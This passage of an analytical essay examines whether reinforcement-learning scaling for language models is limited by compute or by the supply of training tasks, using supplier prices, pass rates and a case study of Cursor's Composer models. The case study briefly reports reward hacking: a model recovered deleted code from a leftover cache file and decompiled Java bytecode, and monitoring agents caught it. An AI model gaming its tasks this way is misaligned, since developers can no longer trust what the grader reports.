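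Developers would probably cut experiments before final runs, because experiments prepare for models that are still a year or more away. A fall in RL's share of research spending would therefore probably be the earliest of these signals. Denain and Wu found stock market filings to be their best source on compute spending so far, and they hope for more when OpenAI and other large developers go public. A filing would help detect this fall only if it separated RL from other research spending for at least two years in a row.

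## Purchases of training environments

RL uses up tasks as well as compute, and developers buy many of them from outside suppliers. Some people think the supply of tasks will limit RL before compute does. The AI researcher Kevin Lu, whom Barber and Denain cite, has argued that producing more environments is one of the main challenges for further progress. Mechanize, a start-up that builds and sells environments, has estimated how many tasks RL would need.

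*The upcoming GPT-3 moment for RL* (Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, 2025), written for Mechanize, measures tasks by how long they would take a person. DeepSeek-R1 trained on about 600,000 mathematics problems, which at five minutes each would take one person about six years of nonstop work. Raising R1's RL compute a thousandfold, to roughly the level of a frontier pretraining run, would require about 6,000 years of tasks if the model repeated each task as often as R1 did. Barnett and colleagues give 10,000 years as the likely order of magnitude. Projects such as Windows Server 2008 and Grand Theft Auto V took a similar amount of human work.

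The calculation used an estimate of R1's RL compute that appears, from DeepSeek's later figures, to be three to four times too high. With the lower figure, reaching the same target would take about 20,000 years of tasks. But a developer that makes more attempts at each task needs fewer tasks to use the same compute, so the true number could also be much smaller.

Like Amodei, Barnett and colleagues expect RL training on a very wide range of tasks to produce skills that transfer to new tasks. But they think existing sets of environments are far too small and narrow for this, so RL could stall for lack of tasks before achieving its best gains.

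### How a model uses up its tasks

A model learns nothing from a task when its attempts all fail or all succeed, so several people Barber and Denain interviewed wanted a pass rate of at least 2–3%, or at least one success in 64 or 128 attempts. The number of attempts matters at such low pass rates because a model that solves a task 2% of the time has only a 28% chance of succeeding at least once in 16 attempts, but a 73% chance in 64 and 92% in 128.

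The minimum also protects against broken tasks. If no attempt succeeds, the task may be impossible, and the developer can't rule that out until a person has solved it without seeing the answer.

At the other end, one interviewee suggested dropping a task once the pass rate reaches about 70%. The model could still learn from such a task, since sixteen attempts would almost always include some failures, but harder tasks are a better use of the compute. There is no agreed cut-off, and Khatri and colleagues kept problems until the model solved them 90% of the time.

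As a model improves, its success rates on training tasks rise through this range and then above it. Some tasks that it always failed also enter the range, so one interviewee recommended starting with a mix of tasks that the model solves 0%, 5% and 30% of the time. Such a mix stays useful for longer, but the developer still has to add harder tasks eventually, and sooner if RL improves the model faster.

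### What suppliers charge

Barber and Denain published their interviews with 18 people early in 2026. Prices varied widely:

| Item | Reported price |
|---|---|
| Most tasks | $200 to $2,000 |
| Especially complex software tasks | Up to $20,000, but rarely |
| Simple copy of a website | About $20,000 |
| Close copy of a complex product such as Slack | About $300,000 |

Kourabi and Patel, who reported the price of a simple website copy, also say OpenAI bought hundreds of such copies to develop ChatGPT Agent, which operates websites for its users. At that price, 500 copies would have cost only about $10 million.

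A copied application can support hundreds of tasks, so its price is spread across them. With 200 tasks, a $20,000 copy adds $100 to the cost of each task and a $300,000 copy adds $1,500. A coding environment often contains just one task, because setting up a code repository is fairly cheap.

Two founders independently told Barber and Denain that an exclusive deal costs four to five times as much as one that lets the supplier sell the same environment to other developers. At that ratio, a task that costs $500 without exclusivity would cost $2,000 to $2,500 with it.

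The interviewees named quality control as the main obstacle to producing more environments. Suppliers can find experts fairly easily, but managing them and checking their work is hard. One researcher worried about contractors using language models to do their work. Another complained that many website copies are too buggy to use. Graders take many rounds of revision before models stop finding ways to cheat. One founder said the company's earnings were limited only by how many tasks it could produce at the required quality.

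At these prices, no developer could afford enough tasks to reach the scale Mechanize describes. Ten thousand years is about 88 million hours. If each task took a person eight hours, that would be 11 million tasks, or $11 billion at $1,000 each. Developers will therefore need much cheaper tasks, many more attempts per task, or skills that transfer well enough that they don't need so many tasks.

### What developers spent in 2026

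The best-known budget figure comes from a September 2025 news report, cited by Barber and Denain, that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments over the following year. Anthropic's actual spending does not appear to be public.

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October to sell shares to the public, is the obvious source for the company's spending on environments. EconoTimes's account of the filing and Sacra's company profile *Anthropic*, which draws on an amended version from November, both give figures for compute but not for purchases of data or environments. According to Sacra, Anthropic's compute and infrastructure expense was $18.8 billion in the first nine months of 2026. If the company spent $1 billion a year on environments at an even rate, nine months would have cost $750 million, or 4% of that amount. Their share of training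 costs would be higher, because the $18.8 billion also covers serving customers.

A larger estimate circulated in the summer. Analysts at SemiAnalysis, Kourabi and Patel's firm, expected the major developers' data budgets to exceed $10 billion in 2026, according to *SemiAnalysis最新对谈* ("SemiAnalysis's latest talk"), 许's summary of their discussion for a Chinese financial news site.

Comparing that forecast with Anthropic's $1 billion wouldn't measure growth, because the forecast covers several companies and "data" can include much more than environments. Developers were already paying people to label data and rate answers before reasoning models arrived. Scale AI, then one of the largest suppliers of such work, had revenue of more than $1.4 billion in 2024, according to Kourabi and Patel.

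Outsiders would struggle to add up the value of these contracts. The Information describes individual teams and researchers making their own deals with suppliers, typically worth between hundreds of thousands and millions of dollars. OpenAI manages its suppliers through a central data team, but Kourabi and Patel say purchasing at Google DeepMind is also spread across teams.

### Splitting spending into price and quantity

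Even an exact total would not show whether tasks were running short. It would have to be split in two:

spending on tasks = number of tasks × average price

In this invented example, a developer's spending quadruples in a year for two very different reasons:

| | Tasks bought | Average price | Spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| First year | 100,000 | $1,000 | $100 million |
| Second year, if it expands | 400,000 | $1,000 | $400 million |
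| Second year, if tasks are scarce | 100,000 | $4,000 | $400 million |

If the developer buys four times as many tasks at the old price, suppliers are keeping up with demand and there are plenty of tasks for RL training. If it pays four times as much for the same number of tasks, the most likely explanations are that good tasks have become hard to get or that the developer is buying better ones.

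To tell scarcity from better quality, it helps to compare the price of a task with the compute a developer spends on it. Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025), in *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute*, estimated that compute for Mechanize. They assumed that a model would soon use 500,000 tokens per attempt and make 64 attempts at each task. They valued the tokens at $15 per million, the price xAI charged its customers for Grok 4's output, because a developer could have sold the same compute to customers instead:

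500,000 tokens × 64 attempts × $15 per million tokens = $480 per training run

Developers reuse tasks in experiments and later models. Using a task five times takes $2,400 of compute. The table shows the task's share of the combined cost in that case.

| Price of task | Compute spent on it | Task's share of combined cost |
|---|---|---|
| $200 | $2,400 | 8% |
| $1,000 | $2,400 | 29% |
| $10,000 | $2,400 | 81% |
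| $10,000 | $24,000 | 29% |

If each task costs $1,000, compute is the larger expense, and halving its price would cut the combined cost of compute and tasks by 35%. If each task costs $10,000, the same halving would save only 10%. Cheaper processors would then do little to help the developer continue scaling, because its main constraint would be the cost of tasks.

The last row shows that prices can rise without scarcity. Erdil and colleagues argue that tasks and compute are worth little without each other, so a developer that spends more compute on each task should also pay for better tasks. For this reason, they predicted in August 2025 that prices would reach a few thousand dollars within about a year without any shortage. If the price of a task and the compute spent on it both rise tenfold, the task's share stays at 29%, so a rising share is better evidence of scarcity than a rising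 price.

The $2,400 estimate is very uncertain. 许 reports gross margins of more than 85% on models that developers sell through their APIs. At an 85% margin, the compute for one task would cost the developer about $360, and a $1,000 task would already be 74% of the combined cost. The $2,400 estimate is right only if the developer could have sold all that compute to customers.

Erdil and colleagues' assumption of 32 million tokens per run may also be too high. In Xiaomi's run, the 16 attempts at a task used about 2 million tokens in total. Leading American developers may use closer to 32 million, but they don't publish the token counts needed to check.

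It is unclear whether prices for the best tasks rose during 2026. According to 许, the SemiAnalysis analysts said that high-quality software tasks now cost more than $10,000 each, whereas early in the year most tasks cost no more than $2,000. These figures are not directly comparable, because only the first is limited to high-quality tasks. According to the earlier interviews, software tasks occasionally cost $20,000, so prices for comparable tasks may not have risen.

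An average price can rise even when no individual price does. Suppose a developer buys equal numbers of $500 and $2,000 tasks, for an average of $1,250. The next year, 80% of its purchases are $2,000 tasks, so the average rises to $1,700. Someone who saw only the averages would report a 36% price increase.

### New subjects, new buyers and old stock

Developers also buy more environments when they apply RL to new kinds of work. The people Barber and Denain interviewed expected rapid growth in office tasks, such as filing expense reports, updating customer records and building spreadsheets. Many of these tasks need copies of commercial software, so they can cost more than mathematics problems, which need no environment. One interviewee thought demand for mathematics might be shrinking, and a founder said training on mathematics transfers less well to other skills.

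If purchases shift from mathematics to office work, spending and average prices will both rise, whether or not RL still works well in mathematics. A developer might be expanding because its methods work in every subject, or switching because they no longer produce enough gains in mathematics. Data on purchases by subject would help distinguish these explanations. Growth in office tasks alongside steady purchases of coding tasks would suggest expansion.

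Total purchases could keep growing for some time after the leading developers cut theirs, as other buyers catch up. Kourabi and Patel wrote in January 2026 that most Chinese developers were still at an early stage of scaling RL, and that Alibaba's Qwen team used only about 5% as much compute for post-training as for pretraining. They also believe that Surge, a large American supplier, sells to Moonshot AI and Z.ai.

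Purchases could also fall while reinforcement learning continues to scale. Developers buy a website copy once and reuse it for later models, so a company with a large collection may need fewer new ones even while training on more environments than ever.

Developers also use environments to test models and to collect successful attempts that another model can learn to imitate, so not every environment goes into RL. One supplier estimated that requests for RL were 10 to 20 times as common as requests for tests, so testing probably distorts the totals very little. Imitation may distort them more. A founder told Barber and Denain that developers behind the frontier tend to prefer it because it is much easier to set up than large-scale RL. It needs only one good attempt per task, whereas RL needs several that differ in quality. Suppliers often don't know how a customer plans to use an environment.

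### Tasks that developers make themselves

Purchases don't include what a developer produces in-house. One founder had seen "substantially more in-housing", which lets a developer avoid paying the supplier's margin and keep its training priorities secret. Kourabi and Patel report that OpenAI is building its own human data team, and that xAI has hired people for this work since the company was founded.

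Roughly 3,000 Meta engineers make tasks and environments full-time. If each cost the company $300,000 a year, Meta would be spending $900 million a year on work that doesn't count as purchases of environments. A developer that moved this much work in-house could appear from its purchases to be abandoning RL while spending more on it.

Google has a further advantage because it owns products such as Docs, Sheets and Maps and doesn't have to copy them for training environments. Its purchases may therefore understate its use of environments more than OpenAI's or Anthropic's do. Other developers get some of the same benefit from partnerships. Anthropic has worked with Benchling, which makes software for biologists, and OpenAI with Shopify and Stripe. Barber and Denain think such partners often help to build environments or tasks, though the terms aren't public.

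Software can also generate tasks from existing code. Kourabi and Patel describe SWE-rebench, a public project that started with about 450,000 code changes from 30,000 repositories. A language model worked out how to install each program, and the software then ran the tests before and after the change. A task was valid only if at least one test failed before the change, every failing test passed after it, and no passing test began to fail. After all the filtering, 21,336 tasks remained, fewer than 5% of the original changes.

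Another project, SWE-smith, creates more tasks from the same code by adding bugs to working programs. Developers can combine the two methods, and Kourabi and Patel think the leading ones probably do. DeepSeek trained V3.2 on 24,667 coding tasks that it had extracted from GitHub. Buying that many at $1,000 each would have cost about $25 million. Private code is also valuable because it can be turned into tasks, and Kourabi and Patel believe that some failed start-ups are bought just for their repositories. Such a deal would appear in a developer's accounts as an acquisition rather than a purchase of training data.

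Barnett and colleagues want to go further and use whole programs as training tasks. In what they call replication training, a model gets a detailed specification of an existing program and must write software that behaves exactly like it. The grader only has to compare the two programs, and the internet has an enormous supply of software to copy. They acknowledge that thorough tests would still take a lot of engineering and that programmers seldom have to reproduce a program exactly. They also doubt that this training would teach a model to manage a project or plan open-ended work.

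How far generated tasks can replace bought ones is disputed. Erdil and colleagues say that cheap generated tasks are less varied and give weaker signals, so developers will move towards work by full-time experts, which Mechanize sells. Developers' choices suggest a larger role for generation. Cursor reported a 25-fold increase in generated tasks for one of its models, and DeepSeek attributed nearly all of V4.1-Flash's gains from post-training to larger and more varied sets of tasks.

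If software can generate the simple tasks, suppliers are left with those that need an expert or a complicated environment. The average price of the tasks developers still buy could then rise, even though tasks as a whole have become easier to get.

### Who reports the demand

Much of the public evidence on this market comes from people who profit from it. Mechanize's essays on the need for more and better tasks end with invitations to join the company. Many of Barber and Denain's interviewees work for suppliers, who benefit if investors believe that demand is growing. A founder gains little by admitting that quality control holds the company back, so that remark is more credible than a forecast that office tasks will "explode", which is also a sales pitch.

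Investors may also hold prices down. Kourabi and Patel counted more than 35 companies selling environments and think Anthropic works with over a dozen of them. They believe Anthropic wants many suppliers to compete so that prices fall, and that the suppliers' investors end up paying part of the cost. Low prices could then hide a shortage for as long as the investment lasted. If investors stopped funding the suppliers, prices would jump even though nothing had changed in RL.

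The Information doubts that the suppliers' boom will last, because little protects them from competitors. If many of them failed, that would be weak evidence that developers had lost interest in RL, because the failures could just as easily result from competition or from developers doing more of the work themselves.

### The price of a useful task

The most informative figure would be what a developer pays for a task its current model can learn from:

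price per useful task = price per task ÷ share of tasks in the useful range

The price per useful problem can rise even if suppliers charge the same. In the *sGPO* experiment, the share of useful problems fell from 53.3% to 36.0% after one pass through the training set. If each problem had cost $1,000, the price per useful problem would have risen 48%, from about $1,880 to $2,780, and a developer would have been paying more to continue RL.

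Price comparisons over time should use tasks that are equally difficult for the newest model at the time, such as those it solves in 5–30% of attempts. Defining difficulty by human working time would be misleading. The price of an eight-hour software task might fall for years, but once models always solved such tasks, a developer would have no reason to buy them for RL. The subject and contract terms should also stay the same, since exclusivity alone can multiply a price by five.

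Even then, a short rise in prices would not be enough to show a shortage of suitable tasks. Suppliers take time to train people and check their work, so a sudden increase in demand can push prices up for a few quarters. A shortage would be much more likely if prices stayed high after new suppliers entered the market and rose faster than the compute spent on each task.

No developer or supplier appears to publish this figure. Barber and Denain give a range of prices at one point in time but not the pass rates of the tasks, and 许 gives a single threshold for high-quality tasks without defining them. Developers could calculate the figure from their invoices and training records. They would also see it change early, because they buy tasks months before releasing the models trained on them.

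Outsiders could get a rough version by surveying the same suppliers every few months. Each supplier would quote a price for a new task in a given subject that the best public model solves in 5–30% of attempts. Anyone who pays for access to that model could check the pass rate on a sample of tasks, so the survey would not have to rely entirely on the suppliers' claims about difficulty.

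## All four signs in one developer's models: Cursor's Composer

Cursor makes a code editor with built-in AI agents. Between late 2025 and August 2026, it released four coding models called Composer and helped train two larger ones, Grok 4.5 and Grok 4.6. It disclosed enough about their training for outsiders to track compute, tasks, release dates and scores together, which no larger developer has done.

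The table gives scores in percent.

| Model | CursorBench 3 | CursorBench 3.1 | CursorBench 3.2 | Terminal-Bench 2.0 | SWE-bench Multilingual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Composer 1 (late 2025) | 38.0 | | | 40.0 | 56.9 |
| Composer 1.5 (February 2026) | 44.2 | | | 47.9 | 65.9 |
| Composer 2 (March) | 61.3 | 52.2 | | 61.7 | 73.7 |
| Composer 2.5 (May) | | 63.2 | 56.1 | 69.3 | 79.8 |
| Grok 4.5 (July) | | | 66.7 | | |
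| Grok 4.6 (August) | | | 69.9 | | |

CursorBench is Cursor's own test, built from its engineers' coding sessions. Cursor makes it harder from time to time, so only scores in the same column are comparable. Composer 2.5 scored 11 points higher than Composer 2 on the same version of the test. Comparing Composer 2's 61.3 with Composer 2.5's 63.2, which come from different versions, would hide most of that gain. The other two benchmarks are public. Terminal-Bench covers command-line work, and SWE-bench Multilingual covers bug repair in several programming languages.

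### Twenty times the RL on the same base

Cursor's *Composer* describes how the company trained the first Composer model with RL inside copies of its own product, running hundreds of thousands of coding environments at once. It does not name the base model. For Composer 1.5, Cursor scaled RL "by over 20x". Digital Applied's *Cursor Composer 1.5* (2026) adds that the base model stayed the same and that post-training used more compute than pretraining.

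A 20-fold increase is 1.3 tenfold steps, so the gains work out as follows:

| Benchmark | Gain in points | Gain per tenfold increase in RL |
|---|---|---|
| CursorBench 3 | 6.2 | 4.8 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 7.9 | 6.1 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 9.0 | 6.9 |

These are slight overestimates, because the increase was more than 20-fold. They are also well below the 15.5 points per tenfold step on OpenAI's AIME chart, and a gap remains after converting to log-odds. But long coding tasks differ so much from contest problems that the comparison is weak evidence about whether Cursor's returns were poor.

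Besides the increase in RL compute, Cursor's *Introducing Composer 1.5* lists two new abilities. The model adjusts how long it reasons to the difficulty of the problem, and it summarises its earlier work when it runs out of context. Both probably raised scores, so the gain from RL compute alone may have been even smaller.

The 20-fold increase in RL compute added relatively little to total training compute. Suppose that RL made up nearly all of the post-training and that Composer 1.5's RL compute just equalled its pretraining compute. Composer 1's RL compute would then have been about 5% of its pretraining compute, and the increase would have raised total training compute only 1.9 times. Another 20-fold increase would have multiplied the total by 10.5. By Ord's argument, Cursor had reached the point where scaling RL further greatly increases total training compute.

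### A new base for Composer 2

About five weeks later, Cursor released Composer 2, built on a different base model, Moonshot AI's open Kimi K2.5. Cursor first continued pretraining Kimi on a large, mostly code dataset, then ran RL. The Terminal-Bench score rose by 13.8 points and the CursorBench score by 17.1, almost three times the previous step's gain on CursorBench. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2* (2026) credits the continued pretraining, which it says provided "a far stronger base to scale our reinforcement learning".

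Kimi K2.5 scored 36.0 on CursorBench in Cursor's harness, below even Composer 1, so Composer 2's 25-point gain over it came from Cursor's own training. How much of that gain came from RL is unknown, because Cursor did not publish a score from between the two training stages or say how Composer 2's RL compute compared with Composer 1.5's. Scores also depend heavily on the harness. On SWE-bench Multilingual, Kimi K2.5 scored 65.1 in Cursor's harness but 73.0 in Moonshot's own report, close to Composer 2's 73.7.

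The Cursor Research Team's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes an experiment on whether better pretraining helps RL. The researchers continued pretraining a smaller model, Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B, with three amounts of compute, evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale. They then gave each version the same short round of imitation training and an identical RL run. The versions that predicted Cursor's own code better before RL, as measured by loss, earned a higher reward after a fixed number of RL steps.

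This agrees with the chess experiments, in which models with a lower pretraining loss also scored higher after the same amount of RL. But the researchers compared only three versions of one model, and they compared rewards at a single point in the run. The better-pretrained versions might have learned faster during RL, or they might have started ahead and kept the same lead. Only faster learning would mean that better pretraining makes further RL compute more effective.

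Cursor considered more than loss when it chose Kimi K2.5 as its base model. DeepSeek-V3.2 predicted Cursor's code better, but it scored lower on an internal test of knowledge about programming libraries (68.9% against 83.2%). Kimi K2.5 also ran efficiently on Cursor's systems.

*Composer 2 Technical Report* also gives evidence on whether RL was reaching a ceiling. During the RL run, the average score and the best score from several attempts both rose, on held-out tasks as well as on CursorBench. Meta had shown something similar for Muse Spark, but only on training tasks. Rush, in *A technical report on Composer 2*, takes the Composer result to suggest that the model was learning new ways to reach solutions. As with Muse Spark, the result could also mean that RL was making very rare successes common.

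### Composer 2.5 runs short of hard tasks

Composer 2.5 started from the same Kimi K2.5 checkpoint. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* describes task saturation during RL, when the model "begins to get most training problems correct". Cursor therefore selected and created harder problems as the run went on. It used 25 times as many generated tasks as it had for Composer 2.

One way to generate a task is to start with a working program and its tests. An agent deletes the code for one feature while keeping the rest of the program working, and the model being trained has to write the feature again. The tests for that feature serve as the grader. Cursor needed a lot of tasks because, at least for Composer 2, it never trained on the same task twice. If the number of rollouts per task is fixed, ten times as many rollouts require ten times as many tasks.

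The model found ways around some of the new tasks. In one case it found a leftover cache file and worked out its format to recover the deleted code's signature. In another it decompiled Java bytecode to reconstruct a missing interface. Cursor caught these cases with monitoring agents, which added to the cost of generating tasks on this scale.

Scores rose by 11.0 points on CursorBench 3.1, 7.6 on Terminal-Bench and 6.1 on SWE-bench Multilingual with the same base model. Cursor had also added a new training method, so the gain can't be credited to the tasks alone. When the model makes a mistake partway through a rollout, such as calling a tool that doesn't exist, the method inserts a hint at that point and trains the model to act as it would have with the hint.

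Outside tests support the scores themselves, but not the size of the gain. According to the DeepLearning.AI article *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*, Composer 2.5 scored 63 on Artificial Analysis' index of coding agents, behind Claude Opus 4.7 at 67 and GPT-5.5 at 65. On CursorBench 3.1, the three models ranked in nearly the same order, and their scores were about as close together.

### What the 85% figure covers

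Articles about Composer 2.5 often say that post-training took 85% of its compute. The number comes from a chart by Cursor. Build Fast with AI's *Cursor Composer 2.5* (2026) reads the chart as showing 7.5% for the original Kimi K2, 7.5% for Kimi K2.5 and 85% for Cursor's own work. BestHub's *Cursor Returns with Composer 2.5* gives the same shares.

The caption on Cursor's product page says that the 85% went into "additional training and RL". That includes continued pretraining, which the other figures in this debate would mostly count as pretraining. Cursor doesn't say how the 85% divides, and the answer changes the ratio a lot:

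| Continued pretraining as a share of Cursor's own compute | RL compute relative to all pretraining |
|---|---|
| None | 570% |
| A quarter | 180% |
| Half | 74% |

The chart is therefore compatible with an RL ratio well above Composer 1.5's or below it. RL's share is at most 85%.

If the bars are proportional to FLOP, we can also use the chart to roughly estimate how much compute Cursor used. Kimi K2.5 has 32 billion active parameters, so by the 6-FLOP rule its 15 trillion tokens of further training took about 2.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP. If this was 7.5% of the total, Cursor's own share was about 3.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about 50 times Epoch AI's estimate for DeepSeek-R1's RL. Even if half of Cursor's share was continued pretraining, it had scaled RL far beyond the first reasoning models.

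We would also expect a high ratio from a company that starts with another company's base model. Moonshot had already paid for the 15% that went into the base model, so Cursor could spend its whole budget on the training that followed.

### The larger model trained with SpaceXAI

In April 2026 Cursor announced a partnership with SpaceX, saying it had wanted to push training much further but was "bottlenecked by compute". The deal gave SpaceX the right to buy Cursor for $60 billion. In May, Cursor said it was training a much larger model from scratch with SpaceXAI (xAI before its merger with SpaceX), using ten times as much total compute. On the estimate above, that would be about 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

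This model is probably Grok 4.5, which came out on 8 July. Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.5* calls it a model "that we trained jointly with SpaceXAI". Before the release, BestHub's *Cursor Unveils 1.5‑Trillion‑Parameter Model Trained on 100K GPUs After Musk’s Acquisition* reported that Cursor's chief executive expected to release the new model within weeks. A post by Elon Musk, reproduced by Backlist, gives the same size, 1.5 trillion parameters, for a Grok base model called V9-Medium. Musk wrote that it had finished training with a lot of Cursor's data and that RL would begin in a few days.

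Neither company seems to have confirmed the match, and Handy AI's *Model Drop* (2026) notes that Grok 4.5's size is unpublished. Musk also wrote that the Cursor data was added during "supplementary training", which suggests SpaceXAI did the main pretraining run without it. "From scratch" may therefore describe the model better than it describes Cursor's part in it.

Grok 4.6 builds on Grok 4.5. xAI's *Introducing Grok 4.6* (2026) says a longer supplementary training run gave "a stronger foundation" for the imitation training and RL that followed. Two days after Grok 4.6's release, Cursor (2026) announced that SpaceX had completed the acquisition and called the model an early look at what the two companies could build together.

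On CursorBench 3.2, Grok 4.5 scored 10.6 points above Composer 2.5, and Grok 4.6 added another 3.2. Grok 4.6 improved more on DeepSWE 1.1, where it scored about 12 points above Grok 4.5. Neither step measures the return on RL, because Grok 4.5 differed from Composer 2.5 in its base model, size and data, and SpaceXAI published no RL multiple for either Grok model.

### Read as saturation on a fixed base

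One can read this history as Cursor exhausting one base model after another. Increasing RL more than 20-fold on Composer 1's base raised scores by 6 to 9 points. Cursor then moved to a new base, which brought much larger gains on two of the three benchmarks. The model built on Kimi K2.5 soon solved most of its training problems, and on the day Cursor announced Composer 2.5, it also announced a model trained from scratch. Cursor kept each base for just two releases, which is roughly what one would expect if Millidge is right that continued training eventually saturates a base model.

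The speed of the first change weakens this reading. Five weeks is very little time for continued pretraining and a large RL run, so Cursor had probably started working with Kimi K2.5 before it released Composer 1.5. It may have switched because a better open model had appeared, even if RL on the old base was still working well.

Composer 2.5 fits this pattern less well. If RL on Kimi K2.5 had been close to its ceiling, harder tasks should have helped little, yet scores rose on all three benchmarks. On Terminal-Bench, the gain was nearly as large as the gain from using 20 times as much RL on the old base model.

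### Read as a series of bottlenecks

The same events also look like Cursor removing its biggest constraint at each stage. Composer 1 had little RL, so Cursor added more. The base model was weak at coding, so Cursor improved it. When the tasks became too easy, Cursor generated harder ones, and when it ran short of processors, it found a partner to supply them. Scores rose after every step, and the held-out results for Composer 2 showed no trade-off between reliability and the range of problems it could solve.

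This account rests partly on Cursor's own explanation, and a company announcing a deal for more compute would naturally say that compute was the constraint. The statement about solved training problems is more credible because Cursor was admitting a difficulty and put substantial resources into responding to it.

The two readings are partly compatible. Task saturation occurred, and budget saturation probably did too, since another large increase in RL would have multiplied Cursor's costs. It is still unclear whether the curve was also saturating on Kimi K2.5.

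The increase in RL compute from Composer 2 to Composer 2.5 is unknown. At a return of 6.1 points per tenfold increase, the 7.6-point gain on Terminal-Bench would take about 18 times as much RL compute. The matching figure for SWE-bench Multilingual is about 8 times. Measuring the gains in log-odds instead of points raises these figures to about 23 and 15. Cursor's returns improved if the actual increase was much smaller than this, and fell if it was 50-fold or 100-fold.

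The 25-fold increase in generated tasks doesn't show how much RL compute grew, because Cursor hasn't said what share of all tasks they were. RL compute would have risen by only about a quarter if generated tasks had made up 1% of Composer 2's training set, and 13-fold if they had made up half. These estimates assume that each task still got one pass, rollouts stayed the same length and the number of other tasks didn't change.

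### How much warning the signs gave

The ratio was the earliest warning sign. It had passed 100% by February, two months before Cursor said publicly that it lacked compute. The shortage of suitable tasks became public only in May, when Cursor released the model for which it had already solved the problem. Release dates showed no sign of trouble, since none of the gaps after Composer 1.5 lasted much more than two months. Purchases wouldn't have shown any either, because Cursor generated the new tasks itself, so a survey of suppliers could have missed the whole increase.

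Cursor is only one company. Until Grok 4.5, it trained its models only for software work, so its scores can't show whether the skills carried over to anything else. It was also catching up with larger developers, so it could adopt a better base model whenever someone released one. A developer at the frontier has to train the next base model itself, which takes longer and costs far more.

The Composer series has probably ended. Handy AI wrote in July that it appeared to be dead, and on 30 November *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* (Bonifacic, 2026) reported that Cursor itself had been renamed Grok Build.
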